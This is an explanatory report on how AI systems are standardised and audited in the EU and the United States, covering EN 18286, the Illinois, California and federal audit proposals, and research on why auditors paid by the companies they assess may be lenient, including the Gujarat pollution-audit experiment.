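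A joint committee called JTC 21 writes the drafts. In a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, the European Commission said that its officials attend the committee's meetings and advise on the law, but do not vote or draft. Once a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC invite public comments. This stage began on 30 October 2025 for EN 18286, according to a copy of a Commission page on Longterm Wiki. The national members then vote. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a sales page for the standard, shows that voting closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

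At that point EN 18286 had no more legal force than ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission still had to decide whether the standard met the request and the law. Its checklist covers, for instance, whether tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. The checklist also favours requirements for products over requirements for companies, which fits poorly with a standard on quality management.

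If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. It cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, and companies that follow that standard now have a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament and member states can still object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

The Commission can also write its own requirements, called common specifications, if the standards organisations deliver nothing usable. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

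### What the presumption does

Suppose Pellworth also makes a system that ranks applicants for nursing jobs, and wants to sell it to hospitals in Germany. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 17 requires Pellworth to have a quality management system. If a German regulator asks for proof, Pellworth can show that it follows EN 18286. The regulator must then start by assuming that Pellworth complies with the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. Without the standard, Pellworth would have to argue point by point that its own procedures were good enough.

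The presumption applies if Pellworth actually follows the standard. Nobody necessarily checks this beforehand, and Pellworth receives no certificate or other document from an assessor. If it skipped half the requirements, it would have no presumption for that half, but its customers might never find out.

EN 18286 is not compulsory either. Pellworth could use its own methods and prove that they satisfy the Act. Most companies will probably prefer the standard, because otherwise they would have to pay lawyers to defend an interpretation that a regulator may reject.

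### What EN 18286 covers and leaves out

Article 17 requires written procedures for designing and testing a system, managing its data, controlling changes, monitoring it after sale and reporting serious incidents, among other things. EN 18286 sets out how to meet these duties in any industry.

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself, covering risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. EN 18286 touches on some of these subjects, but the detailed requirements belong in companion standards. Pellworth could therefore be presumed to organise its testing properly without being presumed to produce accurate rankings.

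European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a note last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that all the companion standards were still in development. They include standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*.

The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers train. It points those developers to a code of practice instead. Following the code can help them show that they comply, but it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

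### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not get this role

The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for how a company manages AI, unsuitable, even though using it could have saved time. It compared the standard with Article 17 of the AI Act and found that the two differ fundamentally in what they mean by risk and in the purpose of their management systems.

ISO's management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose Pellworth's ranking system slightly favours applicants with German surnames. Under ISO/IEC 42001, Pellworth would have to consider the effect on applicants, but it would set its own objectives and decide how much risk to accept. Under the Act, it would have to reduce the risk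 to applicants to an acceptable level, even if it never lost a customer because of the bias.

A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore has no presumption of conformity with Article 17. It may also lack procedures that the article requires, such as a strategy for complying with the Act, a way to report serious incidents to the authorities, and checks on whether a system needs a new assessment after a change.

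Companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse much of that work, though. BSI's page on the British edition, *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), says they can map their existing system to the Act's obligations.

The result is rather strange for buyers, because a company that follows EN 18286 gets the presumption of conformity even if no outsider has assessed it, while a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't get the presumption from that certificate, even though an outside assessor has examined its procedures.

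### Who checks high-risk systems

For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the developer checks its own compliance. Pellworth would examine its own quality management system and technical documents, sign a declaration that its ranking system complies, and put the CE mark on it. Regulators could investigate later, but no third party would have to approve the system before sale.

Only some AI systems need assessment by a notified body, which is an assessor that an EU country has designated for this work. Among the stand-alone systems on the Act's list, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, can currently need it. For AI in regulated products, the requirement depends on the law for that product. Pellworth's system might not be high-risk if it only drafted letters, but if it also calculated doses, it could count as a medical device, and a notified body would probably have to assess it.

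Using harmonised standards can remove the need for a notified body. The maker of a facial-recognition system may do its own assessment if it has fully applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements for the system. If those standards do not exist, or the maker has applied them only in part, it has to use a notified body.

Some product laws offer a similar choice. For example, EU toy law lets a manufacturer skip outside testing if it has followed harmonised standards for all the relevant safety requirements. Suppose a company makes a ride-on car that uses AI to brake before it hits something, and the AI counts as high-risk. Under rules the EU rewrote in July 2026, the company can skip outside testing only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications to all of the Act's requirements for the AI. EN 18286 would not be enough, because Article 17 is not among those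 requirements. Until the Commission cites the companion standards, the company could not use this route for the AI in the car.

In these cases a widely used standard reduces the demand for third-party assessment. This may be reasonable for a simple product, where a good standard leaves little to judge. It is harder to defend for facial recognition, where a developer could follow every step of a test and still choose photographs on which its system performs well. A notified body might notice this, but its approval is no guarantee. The French company PIP sold defective breast implants with a notified body's approval.

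Notified bodies also need time to prepare. Those that already assess products under other EU laws can assess the AI in those products for now if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### Why the duties start late

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

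Late standards were one of the main reasons the duties were delayed. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. If the duties had started on time, companies would have had to comply without any cited standards. According to the regulation, delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for assessing systems also contributed.

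The delay has a lasting effect because systems already on the market when the requirements take effect are treated more leniently. If Pellworth started selling its ranking system in November 2027, the requirements would apply only if it later changed the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

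The Commission originally proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. The final law uses fixed dates, so a committee that falls behind again will not automatically delay the law. Companies would then have to rely on the Commission's guidance and their own judgement, and those that wanted to avoid a notified body by using standards would have to use one.

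### The complaint about who writes the standards

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. It objected that a few large companies dominated the drafting and that the public could not see whom the experts worked for. EU courts had already ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in access to them. The group therefore wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants disclose their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

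The stakes are higher than with ordinary product standards because these standards are used to show compliance with fundamental rights. The EU had never before used harmonised standards and CE marks for that purpose, according to the academic article *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*. A committee that decides how to test a recruitment system for bias, for example, is making a partly political decision.

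The Commission replied that drafting is a private activity, which it monitors but does not control. It argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, because a standard has legal effects only once the Official Journal cites it. It also had no record of the experts' affiliations, since the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each one. Conflict-of-interest rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups would exclude AI developers, whose technical knowledge the committee needs.

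The last point is a convincing argument against excluding developers, but it does not justify keeping their employers' names secret. The argument about legal effects is also weaker than it looks, because the public gains the right to read the standard only after the drafters have made the important choices. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, but commenters cannot see who argued for a requirement or who removed it.

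The Commission cited a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts, which is some evidence against the charge that industry dominates it. But a headcount does not measure influence, and if the independents include consultants, some may have AI companies as clients. The EU also funds groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment in standard-setting, and all four follow the committee's work.

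The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in a letter to the Commission's president that the EU's top court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to minutes and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). The inquiry closed on 25 November 2026. Anjinho found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of finished standards meaningful, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards organisations for more openness (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The drafting rules therefore stay as they are unless those organisations choose to change them.

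### Could European standards become dominant elsewhere?

The Commission wants its AI standards to set global benchmarks, and it has some power to make this happen. An American developer that sells a recruitment system in Germany has the same duties as a German one. A developer that sells the same software everywhere may find it cheaper to use one set of procedures for all its customers.

Legal force also helps a standard before it becomes popular. In the earlier example from Arthur's model, each company that used a standard made it worth £500 more to the next. If the presumption of conformity saved a company £30,000 in legal and assessment costs, it would add as much value as 60 earlier users, and even the first company to adopt the standard would benefit.

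A company with no European customers gets none of this saving. EN 18286 is also full of duties specific to the EU AI Act, so a hospital in Texas has little reason to ask for it. BSI's British edition is weak evidence that the standard is spreading, because BSI belongs to CEN, whose members must adopt all European standards.

ISO/IEC 42001 has a head start outside Europe, and its users can show customers a certificate. Assessors could sell certificates for EN 18286 too, but the Act does not require companies to buy them. Exporters that use ISO/IEC 42001 will probably keep it and add EN 18286, since they can reuse much of their evidence. I expect EN 18286 to become the usual quality-management standard for high-risk AI within Europe, but it probably won't dominate much beyond the Act's reach.

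The companion standards may have a better chance of being adopted outside Europe. A good method for measuring accuracy or keeping logs would work as well there as in Europe, and it would not have to displace ISO/IEC 42001. But buyers elsewhere cannot adopt the standards until Europe finishes them, and every further delay gives those buyers more time to become familiar with AIUC-1 and other rivals.

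## Audit requirements in the United States

The United States has no national equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and states have moved ahead of Congress. Illinois has ordered the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and California has written rules for the auditors. The White House relies on a voluntary accord while Congress considers several bills. These measures will probably make audits routine for frontier developers, but most let each developer or auditor decide what level of safety is sufficient.

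### What Illinois requires

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

A company needs an audit if it has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Pellworth meets neither condition, but the developer of the model behind its letter-drafting system probably meets both.

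The Illinois law covers only catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. The list does not include writing wrong doses in discharge letters, so a hospital would learn nothing about those errors from an Illinois audit.

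From 1 January 2028, each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it handles risks from using its models internally. The annual audits start on the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

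Auditors may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published with redactions. The developer can require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and can forbid them to copy it or take notes. These restrictions protect trade secrets but could make it harder for auditors to defend findings that the developer later disputes.

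The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also explain the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe the kind of information it removed and why. The audit provisions also entitle officials who request the report only to a redacted version.

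A developer that skips the audit or fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. An unfavourable public report would probably worry most developers more than the penalty.

### Auditing a developer against its own framework

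Illinois requires developers' frameworks to cover certain subjects but leaves the content to the developers. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that answers more than 20% of a set of expert questions about making a dangerous virus, and another sets its limit at 60%. If each then trains a model that scores 40%, the first must withhold its model, while the second can release an equally dangerous one and get a favourable audit report.

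The audit would still reveal whether a developer had broken its promises, which outsiders can rarely detect today. Developers also couldn't loosen their frameworks in secret, because the law requires them to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. But if the first developer raised its limit to 60% and gave its reasons, it too could release its model and pass the next audit.

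Illinois can therefore require audits of every large frontier developer without creating a common safety standard. One could still emerge through the developers' frameworks, which must describe how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If all the developers wrote the same standard into their frameworks, every auditor would have to check compliance with it. But the law does not name a standard, and a developer might satisfy this requirement by describing a few borrowed practices.

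Audit methods are more likely to converge, because the law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards. These cover, for example, how to choose which release decisions to examine and how much evidence to collect on each. Even if all auditors used the same methods, they could still be checking each company against a different set of promises.

### Who sets the criteria in California

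On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state designate expert assessors, and AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to undergo audits.

Under SB 813, an AI auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing risk can become an independent verification organisation (IVO). California's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028. Summaries of the law disagree about which body has this duty. The one at the top of GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) names a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission, but the enacted text, lower on the same page, names the agency and does not create a commission.

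The confusion probably comes from the bill's history, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records. In an early version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Later versions replaced the attorney general with the commission, and the last ones replaced the commission with the agency.

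California considered a common standard but dropped it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis of an intermediate version of the bill, the commission would have written two sets of standards for all assessors to use in assessing AI systems. The minimum set would have tested whether a system met California's legal requirements, and the advanced set whether it substantially exceeded them.

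Under the enacted law, applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether each applicant is qualified. One IVO might test a model by sending it thousands of harmful requests, while another might read training records and interview engineers. The state could designate both, and they could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Each IVO must report a summary of its methods to the agency and the legislature every year, so outsiders should at least be able to see why the conclusions differ.

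The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify suitable standards. It must align its criteria with existing professional standards where practicable, and accept audits done for similar purposes if they meet its requirements. The working groups could recommend a single standard, but nobody would have to use it.

Developers have little legal incentive to hire an IVO voluntarily. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive. The presumption in the bill's early version would have given developers a far stronger incentive, much as the EU's presumption of conformity makes EN 18286 attractive before it has many users.

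### The registry of auditors

Under the second law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open its registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If a hospital hired someone to count the dosing errors in Pellworth's letters, the work would fall outside this definition unless its purpose was to audit those controls.

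Registration is a much weaker signal than accreditation. An auditor pays a fee and tells the agency which laws it audits under, which certifications it holds and which standards it uses. The agency publishes this information with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. It can investigate complaints and remove auditors who break the rules, but the law does not require it to test their competence before they start.

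AB 1405 could nevertheless do more for convergence than SB 813. It requires registered auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" that suit the system, as far as such standards exist. Once a standard is widely recognized, auditors have a legal reason to use it, and their use makes it more widely recognized. This resembles Arthur's model of tipping, although two standards can both be widely recognized, and AB 1405 does not require auditors to choose the more popular one.

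Under California's AB 1405, a licensed accountant who follows the AICPA's professional standards automatically satisfies the rules on independence and the contents of reports, as long as the report covers the required subjects. Other auditors have to meet those rules item by item. The law could therefore benefit the AICPA's partnership with AIUC, although it mentions neither AIUC nor its standard. But the AICPA's attestation standards cover how to examine a company's claims, so they would make audits more alike without making the companies equally safe.

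Business groups objected that the state was moving too early. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AI auditing lacked objective standards, and that a registry without them would promote "inconsistent or questionable audit quality", Citizen Portal reports. A supporter from the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits to financial audits, which give the public confidence in companies' accounts. The comparison partly supports Bennett's argument, because financial auditors check accounts against shared rules such as US GAAP, and AI auditors have no comparable rules.

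Bennett was criticising an earlier draft, and the legislature later postponed the start from 2027 to 2029, which gives standards more time to develop. The registry may also help show which standards are most widely used, because each auditor has to list the ones it applies. From 2029, anyone could count how many auditors use ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 or their own method. The count would cover only audits under state law, but no comparable public figures exist now.

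### Whether three similar laws make a national standard

California, New York and Illinois now have very similar laws on frontier models. The California Legislature passed the first, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow the same pattern, and Illinois copied most of the definitions and requirements. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), concludes that the three states have effectively created a national compliance standard, because developers will offer their models both there and in the rest of the country.

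| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes, with monthly updates for employees who report a concern |
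| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Can an equivalent federal rule replace the state's? | Yes | Yes | Only if the federal rule also requires equivalent audits |

The argument is convincing for most of the duties in the table. A developer can write one framework for all three states and report every incident within 72 hours, which also meets California's 15-day deadline. It would have little reason to maintain weaker procedures for users in Texas. The Illinois audit will also matter in other states, because a report on whether a developer follows its framework is equally informative to readers there.

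Levi and colleagues, writing for the law firm Skadden, call the same laws a patchwork. They give New York a catastrophic risk threshold of 100 people, compared with 50 elsewhere, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine describes the definitions as virtually identical. The higher figure probably comes from the RAISE Act before its amendment. Even so, developers have to deal with three authorities, each with its own forms and fees, and any of the three states could change its law independently.

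The three states have mainly standardised disclosure. They agree on which companies must publish a framework and on most of the subjects it must cover, but a developer can comply in all three whether its limit is 20% or 60%. The laws also apply to very few companies, and they set no standard for Pellworth.

More states may soon pass audit laws. MLex (2026), a news service on regulation, expects California's new laws to preview what other states do next year. If each new law accepted an audit done for Illinois, a single annual audit could serve the whole country. If each state required its own, the cost would probably not force states to accept each other's audits. Ten separate audits at $1 million each, roughly the starting price for the second of the four AI Assurance Levels, would cost $10 million. That is at most 2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that Illinois covers, and negligible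 for the largest. A shortage of qualified auditors might put more pressure on states to accept each other's audits.

### How the federal bills treat assessors

Congress could replace this arrangement with one set of rules, but it has not yet passed any of the main proposals, which differ over whether private assessors or government officials should do the checking.

In June 2026 U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Private IVOs licensed under the act would audit whether a frontier developer complied with it and assess whether the developer's safety framework and protective measures were adequate. An IVO assessing adequacy could object to the 60% limit in the earlier example, which an auditor could not do under the terms of the Illinois law. The draft also includes a section on bringing state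 laws on model development under federal control.

A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would analyse the IVOs' reports and develop voluntary guidelines. For example, it could find that most developers used similar tests of whether a model would help with cyberattacks, and recommend the best test to the other developers. This could gradually produce a shared standard, although developers could ignore the recommendation.

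The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own frameworks. The wording of this requirement is very close to that of the Illinois law. Very large developers would also need a licensed IVO to assess continuously whether their safeguards were adequate and to report at least every six months. A company would count as very large if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

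The bill uses many of the same terms as the Illinois law but would cover a different set of companies. Its lower threshold is $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A company that had $600 million in revenue last year but only $800 million in AI spending could need an audit under the Illinois law but not under the bill. A company with $60 million in revenue over three years and $2 billion in AI spending could need an audit only under the bill.

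Two features of the July text could have produced a common standard. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would have set minimum requirements for every developer's framework and for IVO assessments. As in California, applicants for an IVO licence would have proposed their own methods, but the under secretary would have had to find every part of the plan adequate. Once the under secretary had approved one plan, later applicants would have had a good reason to copy it.

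IVOs could still have disagreed about the bill's central test, which was whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose two IVOs agree that a model will bring benefits worth $100 billion and that the worst accident would cost $5 trillion. If one puts the chance of that accident at 1%, it calculates an expected loss of $50 billion and passes the model, while the other puts the chance at 3%, calculates a loss of $150 billion and fails it. Nobody can measure such a probability precisely, so both judgements could be reasonable, and a developer would prefer to hire the IVO with the lower estimate.

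The July text would have put some pressure on lenient assessors. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had already reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy.

The current proposals rely more on the government. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

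Compulsory approval seems the most likely of these ideas to create one standard, even if the law did not contain one. The regulator would soon have a record of approvals and rejections, which developers would study to learn what passed. If the regulator published its reasons, the record could work much like a written standard. Government evaluators inside companies could have a similar effect if they shared their findings with each other and applied the same criteria at each company.

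None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so even a new federal law might not replace the Illinois audits. Illinois would let developers follow a federal rule instead of its own only if that rule required independent audits substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A check by government evaluators might not qualify, so developers with federal officials on site might still need a private auditor for Illinois.

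### The White House accord and its deadlines

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposes federal legislation on frontier AI. The administration's alternative is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed in September. It calls for internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, a team with the authority to act on problems, independent assessments, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

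The companies and the administration's AI task force added deadlines in December. Stan reports that each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

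The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors would presumably use. An auditor could use that month to point out vague or missing requirements while they are still easy to change, but it would then be checking rules it had helped to write, and the accord doesn't define independence. More importantly for convergence, the standards are internal, so each of the six companies could be audited against a different one.

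The signatories could still merge their standards at their regular meetings, and later laws might adopt the common text. But the signatories might set the common standard no higher than what the least careful of them already does.

### A self-regulator on the model of FINRA

One way to reduce that danger is to have a government agency supervise an industry standards body. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is such a body for American stockbrokers. It is a private organisation that writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong. The SEC oversees FINRA and approves its rules.

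An AI body similar to FINRA could hire engineers who understand frontier models and update its tests every few months, which a legislature cannot do. It could also provide a single standard and a single inspectorate, so developers could not shop around for either. But FINRA's authority depends on the law. If membership were voluntary, a developer that disliked a new rule could leave, and the others might weaken the rule to keep it. If no regulator had to approve the rules, the public would have to trust the members to be strict with themselves.

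The accord has neither compulsory membership nor an outside body that approves its standards, so it would need legislation to become a FINRA for AI. Congress seems unlikely to pass it soon. Duball quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson calling consensus on AI legislation "elusive".

Without a federal law, the Illinois audits may do the most to bring developers' standards together, though only indirectly. The first reports should appear in 2028 or soon afterwards, and readers will be able to compare them with the published frameworks. If one developer set a limit of 60% and a competitor chose 20%, the first would have to explain the difference to customers, insurers and journalists. Some developers would probably tighten their limits to avoid having to do so. This would happen only if the frameworks contained comparable figures, which Illinois does not require.

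## When the assessed company pays the assessor

Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to undergo an audit every year, but each developer will hire its own auditor. Pellworth would also choose and pay its own assessor to get a certificate, and if it disliked the result, it would hire a different one next time.

Suppose the assessor discovers that nobody checked the sample letters before two of Pellworth's releases. It could treat this as a serious failure and withhold the certificate, or as a lapse that a written plan will fix. A strict decision might cost it years of fees from Pellworth, and other companies could hear about it and choose a more lenient firm. The assessor loses nothing by being lenient unless a patient is harmed and somebody traces the harm to the audit.

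The patients aren't party to this contract. They didn't choose the assessor, can't dismiss it and probably don't know its name. The hospital could refuse certificates from an assessor it distrusts, but it rarely sees enough of the work to know which assessors to distrust. This arrangement can go wrong without any bribery if the assessor simply gives its client the benefit of the doubt whenever a decision is close.

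### When reputation is enough

Assessors can reply that their reputation is worth more to them than any single client. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, worked out when this is true for credit rating agencies, which judge how likely an investment is to default and charge the companies that issue it. In 2007, an analyst at one agency wrote that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Before the financial crisis the following year, the agencies gave top ratings to many complex investments that later collapsed.

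In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. Good ones never default, and bad ones default with probability *p*. The agency runs a test that gives the right answer with probability *e* and then proposes a rating. It gets its fee, *F*, only if the issuer agrees to publish the rating, and issuers never pay for a bad one. If the agency's test came out badly but it called the investment good anyway, a default exposes the lie and the agency loses *R*, its profits from all future business. Lying therefore pays if

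*F* > *e* × *p* × *R*

The right side is what the agency expects to lose by lying. It equals the chance that the investment really is bad, times the chance that a bad investment defaults, times what the agency loses if it does.

Pellworth's assessor gets its fee whatever it decides, so *F* here would be the future profit it loses by failing Pellworth. Suppose that profit is £100,000, the assessor's tests are right 90% of the time, and exposure would cost it £1 million. If one in five unsafe systems fails in a way that people trace back to the audit, a false pass has an expected cost of £180,000, and the assessor does better to be honest. If only one in ten does, the expected cost drops to £90,000, and the assessor does better to give the false pass. If only one in a hundred does, exposure would have to cost the assessor more than £11 million to make honesty more profitable.

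Reputation should therefore work fairly well for lifts, which fail visibly, and badly for a system that occasionally gets a dose wrong in a letter nobody rereads. It hardly works at all for claims that outsiders can never check, such as how thoroughly a developer tested its AI model. The economic model also overstates how well reputation works, because it assumes that investors always recognise a lie once an investment defaults, which Bolton and colleagues acknowledge is hard in practice.

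A rating agency also has more reason to rate an issuer generously if that issuer brings it a lot of business, and research cited in the paper found that agencies did rate large issuers of complex products more favourably. Six companies signed the White House accord, so an auditor that lost one of them as a client could lose a good part of its frontier work.

Some investors in the model see through inflated ratings, while others trust them. An issuer will pay more for a good rating when more investors are trusting. Agencies are most tempted to inflate ratings in a boom, when trusting investors are common and defaults are rare. Many purchasing officers who buy AI resemble the trusting investors, because they need a certificate only to complete a file. But an assessor in a young market has more to lose from an early scandal, because most of the business still lies ahead, and this favours honesty.

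### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when these incentives change. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the plant and the state regulator. The plants hired and paid the auditors themselves, at an average price of about 24,000 rupees ($480). For most plants, a proper audit cost more than that, up to roughly 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, which suggests that some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

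The sample was all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have these audits. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The experiment ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and made four changes:

- **Random assignment.** Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers picked by lot.
- **Central payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
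- **Re-inspection.** Engineers from independent colleges measured 20% of the readings again, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not where.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-inspections earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000, and the rest 40,000.

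The researchers also had the engineers re-measure pollution at some plants under the old system, and found that the audits there were very unreliable. For particulates, the solid matter in smoke, auditors reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, most of them just below it, but the engineers found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings wrongly showed a plant within the limit.

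Under the new system, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once. They reported violations more often, and were much more truthful, at the plants in the new system, where telling the truth no longer cost them money. So the reform didn't work just by attracting more honest firms. This also counts against a view that Duflo and colleagues cite from earlier research, that auditors find it psychologically impossible to be impartial once they are closely involved with a client.

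About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings typically vary) lower at plants in the new system than at those in the old one. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of this gap, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, while air pollution barely changed.

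Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. This is probably because the regulator seldom threatened severe penalties for smaller violations, so accurate audits gave only the dirtiest plants a strong reason to cut pollution. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

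### What each change can take credit for

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately, so the 80% fall can be attributed only to all four together. The experiment shows that the first three had some effect as a group, because auditors in the new system reported more pollution from the beginning, a year before pay for accuracy started.

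| Change | What it took away | Evidence that it worked by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The plant's power to choose or dismiss its auditor | None |
| Central payment at a flat rate | The plant's power over the fee, and the auditor's need to skip measurements to save money | None |
| Re-inspection | The auditor's confidence that nobody would check | Tentative: auditors reported more accurately at plants in the old system after engineers had re-inspected one of their clients |
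| Pay for accuracy | The equal reward for careful and careless work | Moderate: reported pollution jumped at the new-system plants when the bonus began, but not at the others |

The jump in the last row, 0.26 standard deviations, is large. But every plant in the new system got the bonus scheme at the same time, so the comparison assumes that nothing else changed for those plants at the start of the second year.

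Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, they could shop for a lenient one even if the payment came from a common fund. Without re-inspection, higher pay would give auditors more money for the same invented readings. Even with re-inspection, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned, because plants would keep hiring them for it.

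The experiment lasted only two years, and the effect could fade if, for example, the re-inspectors began colluding with the auditors. It is still the strongest evidence on this question because it measured how a payment reform affected the harm that the audits were supposed to prevent.

### Who bears the losses on AIUC's certificates

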